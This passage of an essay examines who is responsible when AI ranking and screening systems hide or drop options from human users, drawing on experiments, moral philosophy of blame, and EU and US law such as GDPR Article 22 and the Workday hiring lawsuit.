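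The condition is hardest to apply when neither option is truly worse, as with the elderly man's choice between a care home and help at home.

Helping the caseworker reason may be better here than narrowing the options. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two AI assistants for choosing investments, where there is generally no objectively right portfolio. One recommended funds. The other asked users to write down their plan and reasons, then commented on them. Users had slightly better outcomes with the assistant that commented, but got more new ideas for less effort from the one that recommended funds. They were evenly split on which they preferred. The study had only 21 participants, so the difference in outcomes is weak evidence. But an assistant that commented on the caseworker's plan could suggest considering help at home without removing the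 care home from the options.

### A meaningful choice remains

A *false choice*, or pseudo-choice, gives the user several options but no real influence. Faas and colleagues give the example of a system that leaves only one suitable action and one unsuitable one. They argue that it would be unreasonable to hold the user responsible, because the user can only confirm the system's preferred action or cause harm.

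Their own two-action group was close to this position. In the first nine videos, one of the two buttons saved the drone and the other crashed it. The wrong action was tempting, so participants had to use their judgement, but it could only make the result worse than the system's own choice. A designer therefore cannot rule out a false choice by counting the options or asking users how responsible they feel.

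A better test is whether an informed person could have a good reason to pick each remaining option. A choice between a care home and help at home would pass, but a choice between a care home and no care at all would usually fail. So would a choice between two almost identical care homes run by the same company, because it would make little difference to the man which one he got.

One objection to giving users a meaningful choice is that it can lead to deaths or financial losses. The drone participants did best with no choice at all, and if a system were always right, offering other options would only cause more crashes. But real systems make mistakes, and a user with only one option cannot correct them.

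Taking away choice can also have side effects. The participants with only one available action found their work less meaningful than those with two or six, and this effect grew over the ten videos. Faas and colleagues also cite a study of loan officers whose main job was to enter data into an AI system and tell applicants its decision. Some began manipulating the data to influence the result, so they were still using discretion the lender had formally removed, but in a way a supervisor would find harder to see.

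In some emergencies, only one action is acceptable. If a drone must land immediately, adding a button for a worse option would make the operator feel responsible without giving them useful control. If the law permits it, presenting a single recommendation that the operator can refuse would be more honest. Refusing must also give the operator another way to act, such as manual control. Participants in the drone experiment could reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything could not save the drone.

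### The user can see that something is missing

The wildfire game and the drone experiment both met this condition because the removed options stayed on the screen. Neither shows how people behave when a system hides options altogether, as a recruiter's shortlist or a language model's summary often does.

Seeing that an option is missing may not protect the user. In *Multi-Round Human-AI Collaboration with User-Specified Requirements* (Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues, 2026), 50 people completed 1,000 counting tasks. Participants saw a cluttered picture for one second and guessed how many shapes of one kind it contained, giving three consecutive numbers. An AI assistant then showed its own list of plausible numbers. Participants looked again for half a second and could keep or change their guess.

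With one version of the assistant, participants whose first three numbers included the right one dropped it in 5.1% of trials when the assistant's lists included it, and in 35.3% when the assistant left it out. They were free to keep it, so many seem to have treated its absence as evidence against it. Harder pictures may explain some of the difference, since they could mislead both the assistant and the participants.

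If people interpret a missing option this way, the system should also explain why it is missing. The grey buttons in the drone experiment marked actions the system had classified as unsafe. A report at rank 501, by contrast, is missing only because staff have time for 500. A caseworker who knows a report is off the list, but not why, may wrongly conclude that it is harmless.

A language model that writes five options has no excluded options to display, so an office would need its own list of usual options for comparison. When a system leaves 9,500 reports unselected, there are too many to show, and staff may be able to use only a count and a reason, such as "9,500 reports not shown because of limited staff time".

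### The user can recover it

People can choose more accurately when they must pick from a system's shortlist. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, asked 2,751 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories. The strict version of the system required participants to choose from its shortlist, while the lenient version also let them click "Other" and pick any category. Across all the competitive settings, participants were more accurate with the strict version. Presumably, those who could click "Other" rejected a shortlist that contained the right answer more often than they found a right answer that was missing from it.

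The argument against letting users choose options outside the shortlist is strong when they know nothing that the system does not. The study's participants saw the same photographs as the AI model, which was right 84.8% of the time, compared with 76.0% for people working alone. But a doctor who has just spoken to a patient may know something that the model was never given. If that doctor must choose from a shortlist that lacks the right treatment, they will choose a wrong one.

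Some limits are meant to stop the user. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez mention aircraft systems that prevent pilots from taking certain actions, and an easy override could defeat the purpose of such a limit. In other cases, users are allowed to recover missing options but can't do so in practice. A drone operator with seven seconds to act has little time to restore a missing option and assess it. The office's staff could open any of the 9,500 unselected reports, but each one they investigated would displace another. Reserving 20 of the 500 places for reports that staff choose would give them a practical way to recover some.

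Another approach is to let the user propose options before the system removes any. Noorani and colleagues take this approach, with two rules from an earlier framework, *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025). The system must rarely drop a correct option that the user proposed, and it must often add the correct option when the user missed it. To meet these rules, it applies one cut-off to the user's options and another to the rest.

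The system adjusts each cut-off after every case, once the right answer is known. If the target is to drop a correct proposal in no more than 5% of cases, each such error loosens the cut-off for the user's options by 0.95 of a step, and each case without an error tightens it by 0.05. These adjustments cancel out when errors occur in one case in 20. The researchers proved that, however users behave, the long-run error rate exceeds the target by at most a small amount that shrinks as cases accumulate. In the counting experiment, participants abandoned correct guesses more often when the target was 30% than when it was 5%.

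The method works only if someone finds out the right answer after each case, including cases where the system dropped an option. The office never learns whether the reports it closed unread were serious. If it recorded them as correct exclusions, every serious report that the system dropped would tighten the cut-off further.

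## Who is responsible for an option nobody saw

Suppose that in one of the office's 10,000 reports, a neighbour writes that the elderly woman next door no longer opens her curtains and that her son now answers the door. The model ranks it 3,000th. Staff investigate the top 500, and the office closes the rest unread. Two months later, paramedics find the woman malnourished and locked in her bedroom. No caseworker had seen the report, and no manager or programmer had decided to ignore it.

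One argument concludes that nobody answers for this:

1. A user answers for not choosing an option only if they knew of it or should have looked for it.
2. The system removed the option without a sign, so the user did not know of it and had no reason to look.
3. No developer or deployer decided to remove that option in that case.
4. Therefore, no one is responsible.

Philosophers call a related problem the *responsibility gap*. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* summarises the usual version, in which some AI systems are so autonomous that neither their designers nor their users have enough control or knowledge to be responsible for what the systems do, and the systems cannot be responsible either. Zeiser (2024) points out in *Owning Decisions* that most of this debate concerns machines that act for people, such as autonomous weapons and self-driving cars. The office's model only sorts a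 list. If there is a gap here, it comes from the division of work, because everyone involved can truthfully name something they did not know or did not decide.

Another flaw in the argument is that premise 3 clears the developer and the deployer only if people are responsible solely for outcomes they chose individually. But a hospital manager who halves the night staff has to justify the cut, even without choosing which patient will wait too long.

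### What a person must know and control

Philosophers usually say that a person is blameworthy for an action only if the person had enough control over it and knew enough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates this with John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. Mary falls and breaks an arm. We would normally blame John only if he knew what the button did, that pressing it was wrong or would hurt someone, what might happen as a result, and that he could have left it alone.

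Philosophers disagree about how specific foresight must be for someone to be blamed, and this matters a great deal for ranking systems. Some think John must have foreseen that Mary might break her arm. Others think he only needed to foresee that someone might get hurt. The office's manager knows that the model misses some serious reports, but not which ones. If blame requires such specific foresight, the manager may have an excuse for every missed case. The more general requirement is more plausible for decisions that affect many people. Otherwise a factory owner could pollute a river without blame as long as nobody could predict who would fall ill.

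The philosopher Neil Levy argues that people deserve blame only if they believed they had alternatives and understood why those alternatives mattered. On this view, a caseworker who honestly thought a care home was the only arrangement available would not be to blame for choosing it. Carolina Sartorio disagrees, arguing that people can be blameworthy even if they believe they could not have done otherwise, as long as that belief does not interfere with their deliberation. Her exception would rarely apply when a system omits an option, because the omission usually affects how the user deliberates.

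Control also involves causation. We can criticise someone for careless work whatever its results, but we can normally blame them for the woman's injuries only if better work could have made a difference to her.

### Whether anyone should have looked

If John thought the button was a light switch, his ignorance excuses him unless he is to blame for being ignorant. He might be to blame if, for example, he threw away the instructions on his first day or walked past a warning sign without reading it. Philosophers call such an earlier failure a *benighting act*. The words "should have looked" in premise 1 cover such cases.

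A user's duty to look is stronger for some omissions than for others. A caseworker arranging care for an elderly man will have learned that paid help at home exists. If a system recommends only a care home and the caseworker forgets the alternative, the case resembles another example in the encyclopedia, in which a babysitter forgets a child's dietary restrictions and serves food the child is allergic to. The babysitter seems blameworthy for failing to use what they knew. But the caseworker has a partial excuse, because people easily stop checking once software seems to be checking for them, as the prescribing experiment showed.

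The caseworkers who never saw the neighbour's report could not have forgotten it. To find it, they would have had to read through closed reports, but the 500 at the top already took up their working time. They could not have checked the model's scores either. Zeiser cites work arguing that users of opaque systems often lack the means to check for errors, so expecting them to do so may overburden them. It is unreasonable to blame people for not doing what they had neither the time nor the expertise to do. The caseworkers do have smaller duties, such as asking what happens to the other reports and speaking up if no case of an isolated old person reaches them all winter.

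The manager can do more to look, by ordering a check of closed reports. Suppose this manager never did and never thought about it. Wieland (2020) describes two rival views of such failures in *Ethics of ignorance*. *Volitionism* holds that people are to blame for their ignorance only if they were aware that they had to inform themselves better. *Attributionism* holds that they are to blame whenever their ignorance comes from a lack of moral concern. In *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, Rudy argues that volitionism relies on too narrow an idea of control, and proposes one based on people's capacities instead.

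Of the three views, volitionism is the most lenient towards the manager. Under it, a manager who knew that the closed reports needed checking and skipped it would be to blame, but one who never thought about them would be excused unless the thoughtlessness came from some earlier failure. The manager would need to have been aware of that failure too, so the search for blame could go back indefinitely. An organisation could then protect itself by being incurious. On the other two views, the manager who never thought about the reports is probably to blame, because anyone who runs a screening system can realise that it misses people, and never wondering about them suggests a lack of concern.

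Premise 2 also proves less than it seems to. The caseworkers may be excused because nothing alerted them to the neighbour's report, but nothing alerted them because someone else chose to design a screen that lists 500 reports and doesn't show how many others there are.

### Choices made before the report arrived

People chose the model's target, the cut-off and the number of staff, although nobody chose to drop the neighbour's report. Suppose the developer trained the model to predict whether investigators would confirm a report, because the office's files recorded that outcome, and a manager approved this target without asking which dangers are hard to confirm. A report about drawn curtains, and others like it, would then tend to score low.

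Pamuk, a political theorist at Oxford, argues in *Beyond Transparency* that governments should explain and justify choices of this kind. One popular alternative is the *counterfactual explanation*, which tells people what would have changed their result. The office might tell the neighbour that her report would have reached the top 500 if she had mentioned bruises. That could be true and help her next time, but Pamuk objects that such explanations place responsibility for the outcome on the individual. Here, the office would be blaming the neighbour's report for a fault in its own target. Pamuk is also sceptical of publishing technical details of the model, because few citizens could understand them and private experts would gain the most power.

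Pamuk proposes a *system-level justification* instead. Officials would explain, in terms the public can follow, how a system distributes benefits and burdens and how that distribution meets standards set through politics. Pamuk applies the idea to several systems, including the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which estimates the risk that a child will come to harm at home. In the case of the elderly woman, the office would have to explain why it searches for the dangers it can most easily prove while people in other kinds of danger wait, and it could not answer that nobody had picked out her report.

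So premise 3 is true but does not excuse the people who set up the system. Even so, if the target was reasonable, the office had as many staff as it could afford, and someone regularly checked the closed reports, perhaps nobody is to blame for a particular miss. The office would still owe the woman's family an explanation, because a duty to explain does not depend on having done something wrong.

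### Whose judgement a decision reflects

Zeiser raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed on whom to blame. The person to blame for a decision, the person who can justify it and the person whose decision it was may be three different people. For example, a manager may take the blame for an employee's choice. Zeiser calls the last of these relations *attributability*: a decision is attributable to a person if it reflects their own value judgements.

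Zeiser's example is Susan, a recruiter who values diversity and specialist skills and is wary of workaholics. She has too many applications to read, so she uses an AI tool to rank them. She understands roughly how it works, but not how it weighs experience against education or how it treats a commitment to diversity. If she follows its suggestions, she makes the hiring decision, but some of the values behind it are not hers. An *attributability gap* arises when a tool's built-in values significantly affect a decision and the decision-maker has not endorsed them.

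When the tool leaves candidates out, the gap is harder for Susan to see. She may read every application on her shortlist carefully and choose by her own standards. That choice is hers, but the rejection of everyone else reflects the tool's weights, and she could not explain it to an applicant who asked.

Zeiser suggests that Susan could examine the tool's values and endorse them, or adjust them to match her own. She needs to know what the tool treats as valuable, so a coincidental match with her values would not be enough. A third approach is to build tools that supply facts without value judgements, although Zeiser finds complications with this too. That approach is not available for a ranked shortlist, because any rule for ordering candidates has to treat some things as more important than others.

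One objection is that a human assistant who sorted the applications would create the same gap. That is partly right, but Susan could ask an assistant about a borderline candidate and get reasons. A more serious objection is that decisions in public offices should follow the law and public policy instead of a caseworker's personal values, so it may not matter much whether the caseworkers endorse the target. It still matters whether someone with the authority to set policy understood and endorsed it. The manager who approved it without asking about hard-to-prove dangers did not fully understand it.

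### Whether ranking a case low is an act

Many people think it is worse to harm someone than to fail to help. If a low rank is only a failure to help, the office has less to justify.

The answer depends on what would have happened otherwise. Without the office, nobody would have investigated the neighbour's report, so by that comparison the office merely failed to help. But if the office had previously picked 500 reports at random, the neighbour's report would have had a 5% chance of selection, which the ranking reduced to zero. Patients whose urgent scans the radiology software missed lost out in a similar way, because they waited longer than they would have if scans had been read in order of arrival.

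A ranking cannot raise one case without lowering another. Random selection would find about 20 of the 400 serious reports, while the model finds 300. The same act lets the office find 280 more people and takes away the woman's 5% chance, so it makes little sense to credit the office with an action for finding them and call her loss the result of inaction.

Even if ranking a case lower counts as an act that disadvantages someone, it can still be justified, as when a hospital treats the sickest patients first. The person affected can reasonably ask for the justification. An office that exists to protect people from danger could justify ranking a case lower because other people were in greater danger, but not because this person's danger was harder to prove.

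The distinction between action and inaction also matters less for accountability than for blame. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) cites a definition of accountability that covers "actions or inaction". The office has to explain the low rank in either case.

### Power over the agenda

In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that people exercise power by keeping matters off the agenda as well as by winning open disputes. A council leader who never schedules a debate on rents can protect landlords without winning a vote. In a passage quoted by the course provider FutureLearn, they wrote that a person or group has power to the extent that it "consciously or unconsciously" creates or reinforces "barriers to the public airing of policy conflicts".

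The last two words bear on premise 3, because on this account the office can have power over which dangers get attention without anyone intending to suppress a report. The effect can also grow over time. If reports of isolated old people rarely reach the top 500, investigators will rarely confirm one. The problem will then look uncommon in the office's annual figures, and a model retrained on those figures will rank such reports low again. Staff may never argue about whether to spend more on isolated old people, because nothing they see prompts them to consider it.

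A person can have power without being to blame for how it is used. Debnam (1975) objected in *Nondecisions and Power* that Bachrach and Baratz's idea of a "nondecision" did not separate covert control from a more general *mobilisation of bias*, in which an institution's ordinary values and routines favour some issues over others. A manager who chose a target to keep embarrassing cases out of sight would be exercising covert control, while one who used whatever outcome the files happened to record would be part of a general bias. The neighbour's report would rank the same in both offices, but the first manager would deserve much more blame.

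Debnam also thought that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything the new concept was meant for. This is largely true of ranking systems, and it helps investigators. Researchers who study town politics may struggle to show why an issue never came up, but someone in the office chose the ranking system's target and cut-off, and an investigator can ask who that was and what they knew.

### Rival answers, and one missed case

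The best argument for holding the user responsible is that the user makes the final decision and knows most about the person it affects. In UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), two physicians, Parsons and Rodman, argue that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes, because AI cannot take over weighing a patient's circumstances, accepting risk and taking responsibility for the outcome. Most legal experts also hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. A more practical argument is that spreading responsibility may weaken oversight. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* warns that clinicians may feel less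 accountable and become less vigilant when many parties are involved. The drone operators with a single available action similarly felt less responsible.

These arguments work best for options the user saw or could have thought of. *Implementation challenges of artificial intelligence (AI) in primary care* reports interviews with family doctors in London. One imagined an algorithm for treating high blood pressure that misses the one patient with a narrowed kidney artery, who then has a stroke. "Who's accountable for not having picked up that diagnosis?" the doctor asked. Users may also have reason not to look beyond the system's list. In *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, Bettelheim (2026) reports research finding that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. It would be unfair to penalise doctors for departing from a system's advice and also hold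 them solely responsible for whatever it leaves out.

The argument for holding the deployer responsible is that it controls the cut-off and the staffing, and can check cases the system did not select. Berz, a legal scholar at Oxford, argues that responsibility in AI-assisted care must depend on whether the institution has validated the system and whether doctors can understand it, not just on statistical performance. But a deployer may have to rely on the developer's claims. Hospitals that bought Epic's first sepsis model had the company's accuracy figures, which the Michigan researchers could not reproduce.

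Developers have the most influence over the target, and one poor choice can affect every customer. The manufacturer of the cost-based algorithm was able to try a better target for millions of patients at once, which no doctor or hospital could do alone. But developers may not know how many cases a customer can handle or what happens to the rest. Making them solely responsible could also encourage them to stop narrowing the options. Another of the London doctors predicted that technology companies that wanted no risk would list every possible diagnosis.

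The remaining answer is to hold every party responsible. Organisations can distribute responsibility by giving each party its own duties. The American Medical Association takes this approach for physicians, developers and healthcare organisations, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). Agyei proposes a similar division of duties, from a system's design to its correction. Alternatively, the parties can share responsibility and answer for decisions jointly. Bagave and colleagues favour this because decisions made with AI depend on several parties, and because joint accountability discourages them from looking for a scapegoat. The danger of sharing responsibility is that each party expects another to act.

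The elderly woman's case shows how little some of the possible improvements would have done for her:

| Who could have acted | What they could have done | Would it have led staff to her? |
|---|---|---|
| A caseworker | Open one closed report at random | A chance of 1 in 9,500 |
| The office | Double its capacity to 1,000 investigations | No, because her report ranked 3,000th |
| The office | Reserve 50 of the 500 places for randomly chosen lower-ranked reports | A chance of about 1 in 190 |
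| The developer and the office | Choose a target that does not favour dangers that are easy to prove | Possibly |

The caseworkers are not responsible for the omission. The office is to blame for never checking its closed reports, though a modest check would almost certainly have missed this one. The lack of checks did let the problem with the target go unnoticed, and several years of checks might have revealed a pattern in time to help her.

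The choice of target is the most likely cause, and there is a strong argument that the developer and the manager share responsibility for it. The developer knew what the model predicted but may not have known that isolation is hard to prove. The manager knew, or could easily have learned from the caseworkers, which dangers are hard to prove, but did not ask how this affected the scores. Each had a duty to tell or ask the other. The office could test whether the target was the cause by training a second model on a better target and checking where it ranks the neighbour's report.

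When the office and the developer share responsibility, the woman's family should not have to work out whom to approach. The office chose the system and closed the report, so it should answer to the family first and settle the developer's part separately.

### Whom people blame

When AI is involved in a medical injury, people tend to blame the hospital more. Two studies published in 2026, led by Jungmin Choi and Yeun Joon Kim, examined reactions to *adverse events*, which are unintended injuries caused by medical care rather than the patient's disease. They can include harm from a misleading or delayed diagnosis. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Healthcare's AI problem isn't technology, it's trust* describes the results. The first study compared reactions to events attributed to AI, to a human doctor or to both. Participants held the hospital more responsible when AI was involved than when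 only a doctor was. The University of Cambridge's Institute of Metabolic Science reports that they were also more likely to complain and to consider legal action.

The second study compared three ways for a doctor and an AI system to work together. The AI did the main task with limited oversight, produced an output for the doctor to review, or gave input that the doctor combined with an independent assessment. Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible in the third arrangement and said they would be less likely to complain.

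This reaction is partly reasonable, because a doctor who makes an independent assessment is more likely to think of a diagnosis the system left out than one who only reviews its output. But the researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from *presenting* AI as part of a collaborative process, and a hospital could do that without giving doctors enough time to make their own assessments. If the system then failed to show the doctor a patient's case, the doctor's visible involvement would reduce complaints against the hospital without making the patient any safer.

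The two studies focused on the hospital, so they do not show how people would divide blame among everyone involved. Survey results are mixed. *From Assistance to Autonomy* summarises surveys in which the public mostly held physicians responsible, while physicians more often pointed to developers and institutions. But in *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 76% of patients said the hospital should be accountable for a misdiagnosis, 70% the radiologist and 55% the developer. These figures add up to far more than 100%, so many patients evidently thought more than one party should be accountable.

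Other experiments concern advice that the doctor saw. In a mock-jury study described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), an AI system flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist missed. Participants sided with the injured patient less often when the radiologist had done an AI-assisted double read rather than a single read. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, a doctor accepted or rejected an AI system's recommended chemotherapy dose, and the patient came to harm. A study of omissions would instead describe the same injury twice, once with a system that showed the correct diagnosis and once with a system that left it out, and have participants divide responsibility among the doctor, the hospital and the developer.

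Even that study would only measure opinion. People may blame whoever is most visible, and few would think of the person who chose a training target years earlier.

### Repairing lost alternatives

Repair can begin before everyone agrees on whom to blame. Ji proposes counterfactual reparation, pointing out that people who follow a path that later fails may have lost time, confidence, official standing and the chance to return to other paths. The remedies include opportunities to revisit a decision, second chances, and support for people who want to return to a path that an earlier recommendation displaced. Ji also wants institutions to keep alternatives visible before people make an irreversible commitment.

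Ji focuses mainly on large personal decisions, such as choosing a career, and people making those decisions usually know that they followed some advice. But someone whose report ranked 3,000th may not know that reports were ranked at all. The office would therefore have to look for the people affected instead of waiting for complaints. Once it found the fault in the target, it could correct the model, rescore the past year's 9,500 closed reports and investigate those that rose furthest.

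Those investigations would take staff away from new reports, so repairing one omission could cause another unless the office found extra money. *Diffused responsibility*, which discusses AI in clinical decisions, suggests that the parties could pool the financial risk and share liability according to the degree of risk in each case. Such a fund could pay for more investigators before anyone proved who was at fault. The paper also calls for support for clinicians and for places where patients can complain and have the harm they suffered recognised.

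Some losses cannot be reversed. A rejected applicant cannot have a job that somebody else now holds, though the employer can read the application properly and consider the applicant for the next vacancy. It is also not always clear what a person lost. The applicant at rank 501 might not have been hired from rank 500 either, so a fair remedy would often be a proper chance of selection instead of the job. If a better target would have brought the elderly woman's report to the top, she lost more than a chance. The office cannot return the two months, but it can tell her what happened, pay for her care and look for other people whose reports it closed for the same reason.

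## What the law requires of developers, deployers and users

Few laws mention people whom a system leaves out. Most legal duties arise from a decision, an injury or a product. The office closed the elderly woman's case unread at rank 3,000, and her family would have to show that her omission involved one of these before anyone legally owed them an answer.

### Is a low score a decision?

The main European rule is Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation can take such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them, or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the person must be able to ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and challenge the decision.

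In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself a decision if the organisation that receives it "draws strongly" on it. A lender had refused a loan to a woman known as OQ, who then asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, about her data. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method, but kept the factors and their weights secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan almost every time the score was too low.

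The judges wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation, and the bank could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

That reasoning applies to ranked lists. A recruiter who reads the top 50 of 1,000 applications makes a human decision about those 50, but only the software has assessed the other 950. The same system can therefore support human decisions about the applicants it selects and make automated decisions about the rest. The GDPR's preamble lists recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers. Article 22 would probably also cover the office's 9,500 closed reports, at least where a report concerned an identifiable person in serious danger. A national law could still authorise the practice if it included safeguards.

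Article 22 is harder to apply to deprioritisation. OQ was refused a loan outright, whereas a radiologist eventually reads every scan. Waiting an extra 23 minutes would rarely affect a patient significantly in the legal sense, but an extra six months on a housing list might. Article 22 also does not cover someone who never entered the candidate set, such as a caller who gave up before leaving any details, because the office held no data about that person to process.

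In its judgment, the Court described Article 22 as a prohibition that applies whether or not the person invokes it. A regulator can therefore investigate an office's cut-off without waiting for a complaint from someone below it, which is particularly useful to people who do not know that a system left them out.

Anyone who does find out can ask for an explanation. According to a CJEU press release, an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The firm later gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. In February 2025 the Court ruled that she was entitled to an explanation, in a form she could understand, of the procedure and principles that the firm had actually applied to her data. A formula alone would not be enough. A firm that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed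 material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result. This is the counterfactual explanation that Pamuk criticises, and it explains a credit score better than a rank. Whether a report reaches the top 500 depends on the other 9,999 reports as well as its own text, so an accurate explanation would have to describe those reports too, which would involve other people's data.

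Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions and make such decisions easier. By March the member states' first draft appeared to omit the change to Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the member states had settled their position on 21 October. Final negotiations cannot start until the European Parliament agrees its own position, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. Until the institutions pass a new text, Article 22 applies as the Court has interpreted it. Britain, which kept the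 GDPR when it left the EU, has already loosened its own version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

### Job applicants whom software screened out

Discrimination law can protect people with low scores even if nobody meant to exclude them. In the United States, an employer may be liable for a selection method that disproportionately excludes a protected group, such as older applicants, unless the employer can justify the method. The leading case on AI screening is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to handle job applications, in 2023. He claims that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before any employer considered him (Hale, *Workday accused of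 AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

Mobley sued the developer, Workday, instead of the employers. In July 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, because Mobley had plausibly alleged that they delegated the task of rejecting candidates to Workday's software. In May 2025 she provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of a group, which more than 15,000 people have since joined. In June 2026 she again refused to dismiss discrimination claims, as Sellers reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (2026). Claims under California law could also go ahead because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

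To belong to the age group, a person must show that Workday's AI features "scored, sorted, ranked, or screened" them. The test therefore covers applicants the software placed low on a list as well as those it removed. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes three features in dispute. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting, and Spotlight measures how well an application fits a vacancy. Fetch finds past applicants a recruiter might want to approach, so the people it passes over may never have heard of the vacancy.

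On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse a wider class action and to break up the age group. It calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", which is close to what SCHUFA said. It points out that each customer chooses whether to turn the features on and how to configure them, and that recruiters decide whom to reject. It also says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of the 15,000.

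One of Workday's arguments is that the applicants' statements describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. But most job applications fail whatever software the employer uses, so a list of failures cannot show whether a feature made older people fail more often. Showing that would take success rates by age, with and without the feature, and the applicants have not supplied those either. According to Workday, their expert declined to give an opinion on causation and did not analyse age, because the data the applicants had obtained did not include it.

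American law can in principle protect an applicant whom no recruiter saw, but the applicant has to prove that the software scored them, and only Workday and the employer hold the records. The protection also covers only discrimination, so good applicants have no claim of this kind if a bad model rejects them at random, regardless of age, race or sex. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether Workday's features discriminated against anyone.

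### A patient whom the system did not flag

Negligence law covers injured patients whether or not a system showed their case to a doctor. A patient must generally prove that a doctor or hospital owed them a duty of care, fell below the required standard, and caused them harm by doing so. A missing alert does not excuse a doctor who had the patient's symptoms in front of them and failed to act as a competent doctor would. If the system never showed the patient's case to the doctor, the hospital is the more likely defendant. The hospital might, for example, have copied another hospital's cut-off without testing it, or reduced nurses' checks because it expected the software to raise an alarm.

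Causation is often harder to prove. Most of the sepsis patients whom Epic's first model missed received timely antibiotics anyway, so the missing alert did not delay their treatment. The others would have to show that staff would have acted on an alert and that acting sooner would have prevented the injury. A patient whose scan waited an extra 23 minutes in the radiologist's queue would have to prove that the delay caused harm.

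English law makes it especially difficult to win compensation when the patient was already seriously ill. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had wrongly told a man that a lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected his claim by three to two because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. Applied to screening, the rule could leave a large harm without a remedy. Suppose a model's cut-off delays treatment for 1,000 people and lowers each one's chance of survival from 40% to 35%. About 50 more people will die, but none of the families can show that their relative would probably have lived with prompt treatment. Some American states do compensate patients for a lost chance, as the highest court of Massachusetts did in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008).

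The patient may also be able to sue the developer. A new EU directive on product liability treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Patients injured by a defective product do not have to prove that the developer was careless. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the patient shows that it is likely. The directive covers death, injury and damage to property or data, so it would not help a rejected job applicant. It also leaves courts to decide when a missed case amounts to a defect. Every screening tool misses some patients, and a developer that accurately publishes the share of cases its tool detects can argue that nobody was entitled to expect a higher share.

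### Who must be told

A person cannot use most of these rights without knowing that a system ranked them. Four European and public-sector rules deal with this differently:

| Rule | What people receive | Does it reach someone whom no user saw? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Advance notice that automated decisions take place, and an explanation on request | Yes, if leaving them out counts as a decision |
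| Digital Services Act | A statement of reasons, sent without a request, when a platform removes or demotes a post | Only if the platform acted because the post broke the law or its terms |
| AI Act | Notice that a high-risk system is in use, and an explanation of certain decisions on request | The notice does; the explanation depends on what counts as a decision |
| Public registers | A general description of each system | Not individually |

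The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, comes closest to regulating deprioritisation by name. Article 17 requires a platform that restricts a post's visibility to tell the user why, and it expressly covers demotion. The explanation must identify the rule the post broke, disclose any use of automation and say how to appeal. In July 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had breached the Act by making a user's account harder to find without properly explaining why. In a companion ruling, the court treated the restriction as an automated decision under the GDPR.

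The duty does not extend to ordinary ranking. If a video loses its place in a feed because other videos scored higher, its maker gets no notice. The platform only has to describe in its terms the main factors behind its recommendations. An older EU regulation, 2019/1150, requires something similar for businesses that sell through online marketplaces, but the pending Digital Omnibus would repeal it, as a Council of the EU (2026) working document shows. The limit is practical, because every item in a ranking except the first ranks below another. However, a person whose report the office closed has no visible sign like the shrinking audience that someone who posts a video can see.

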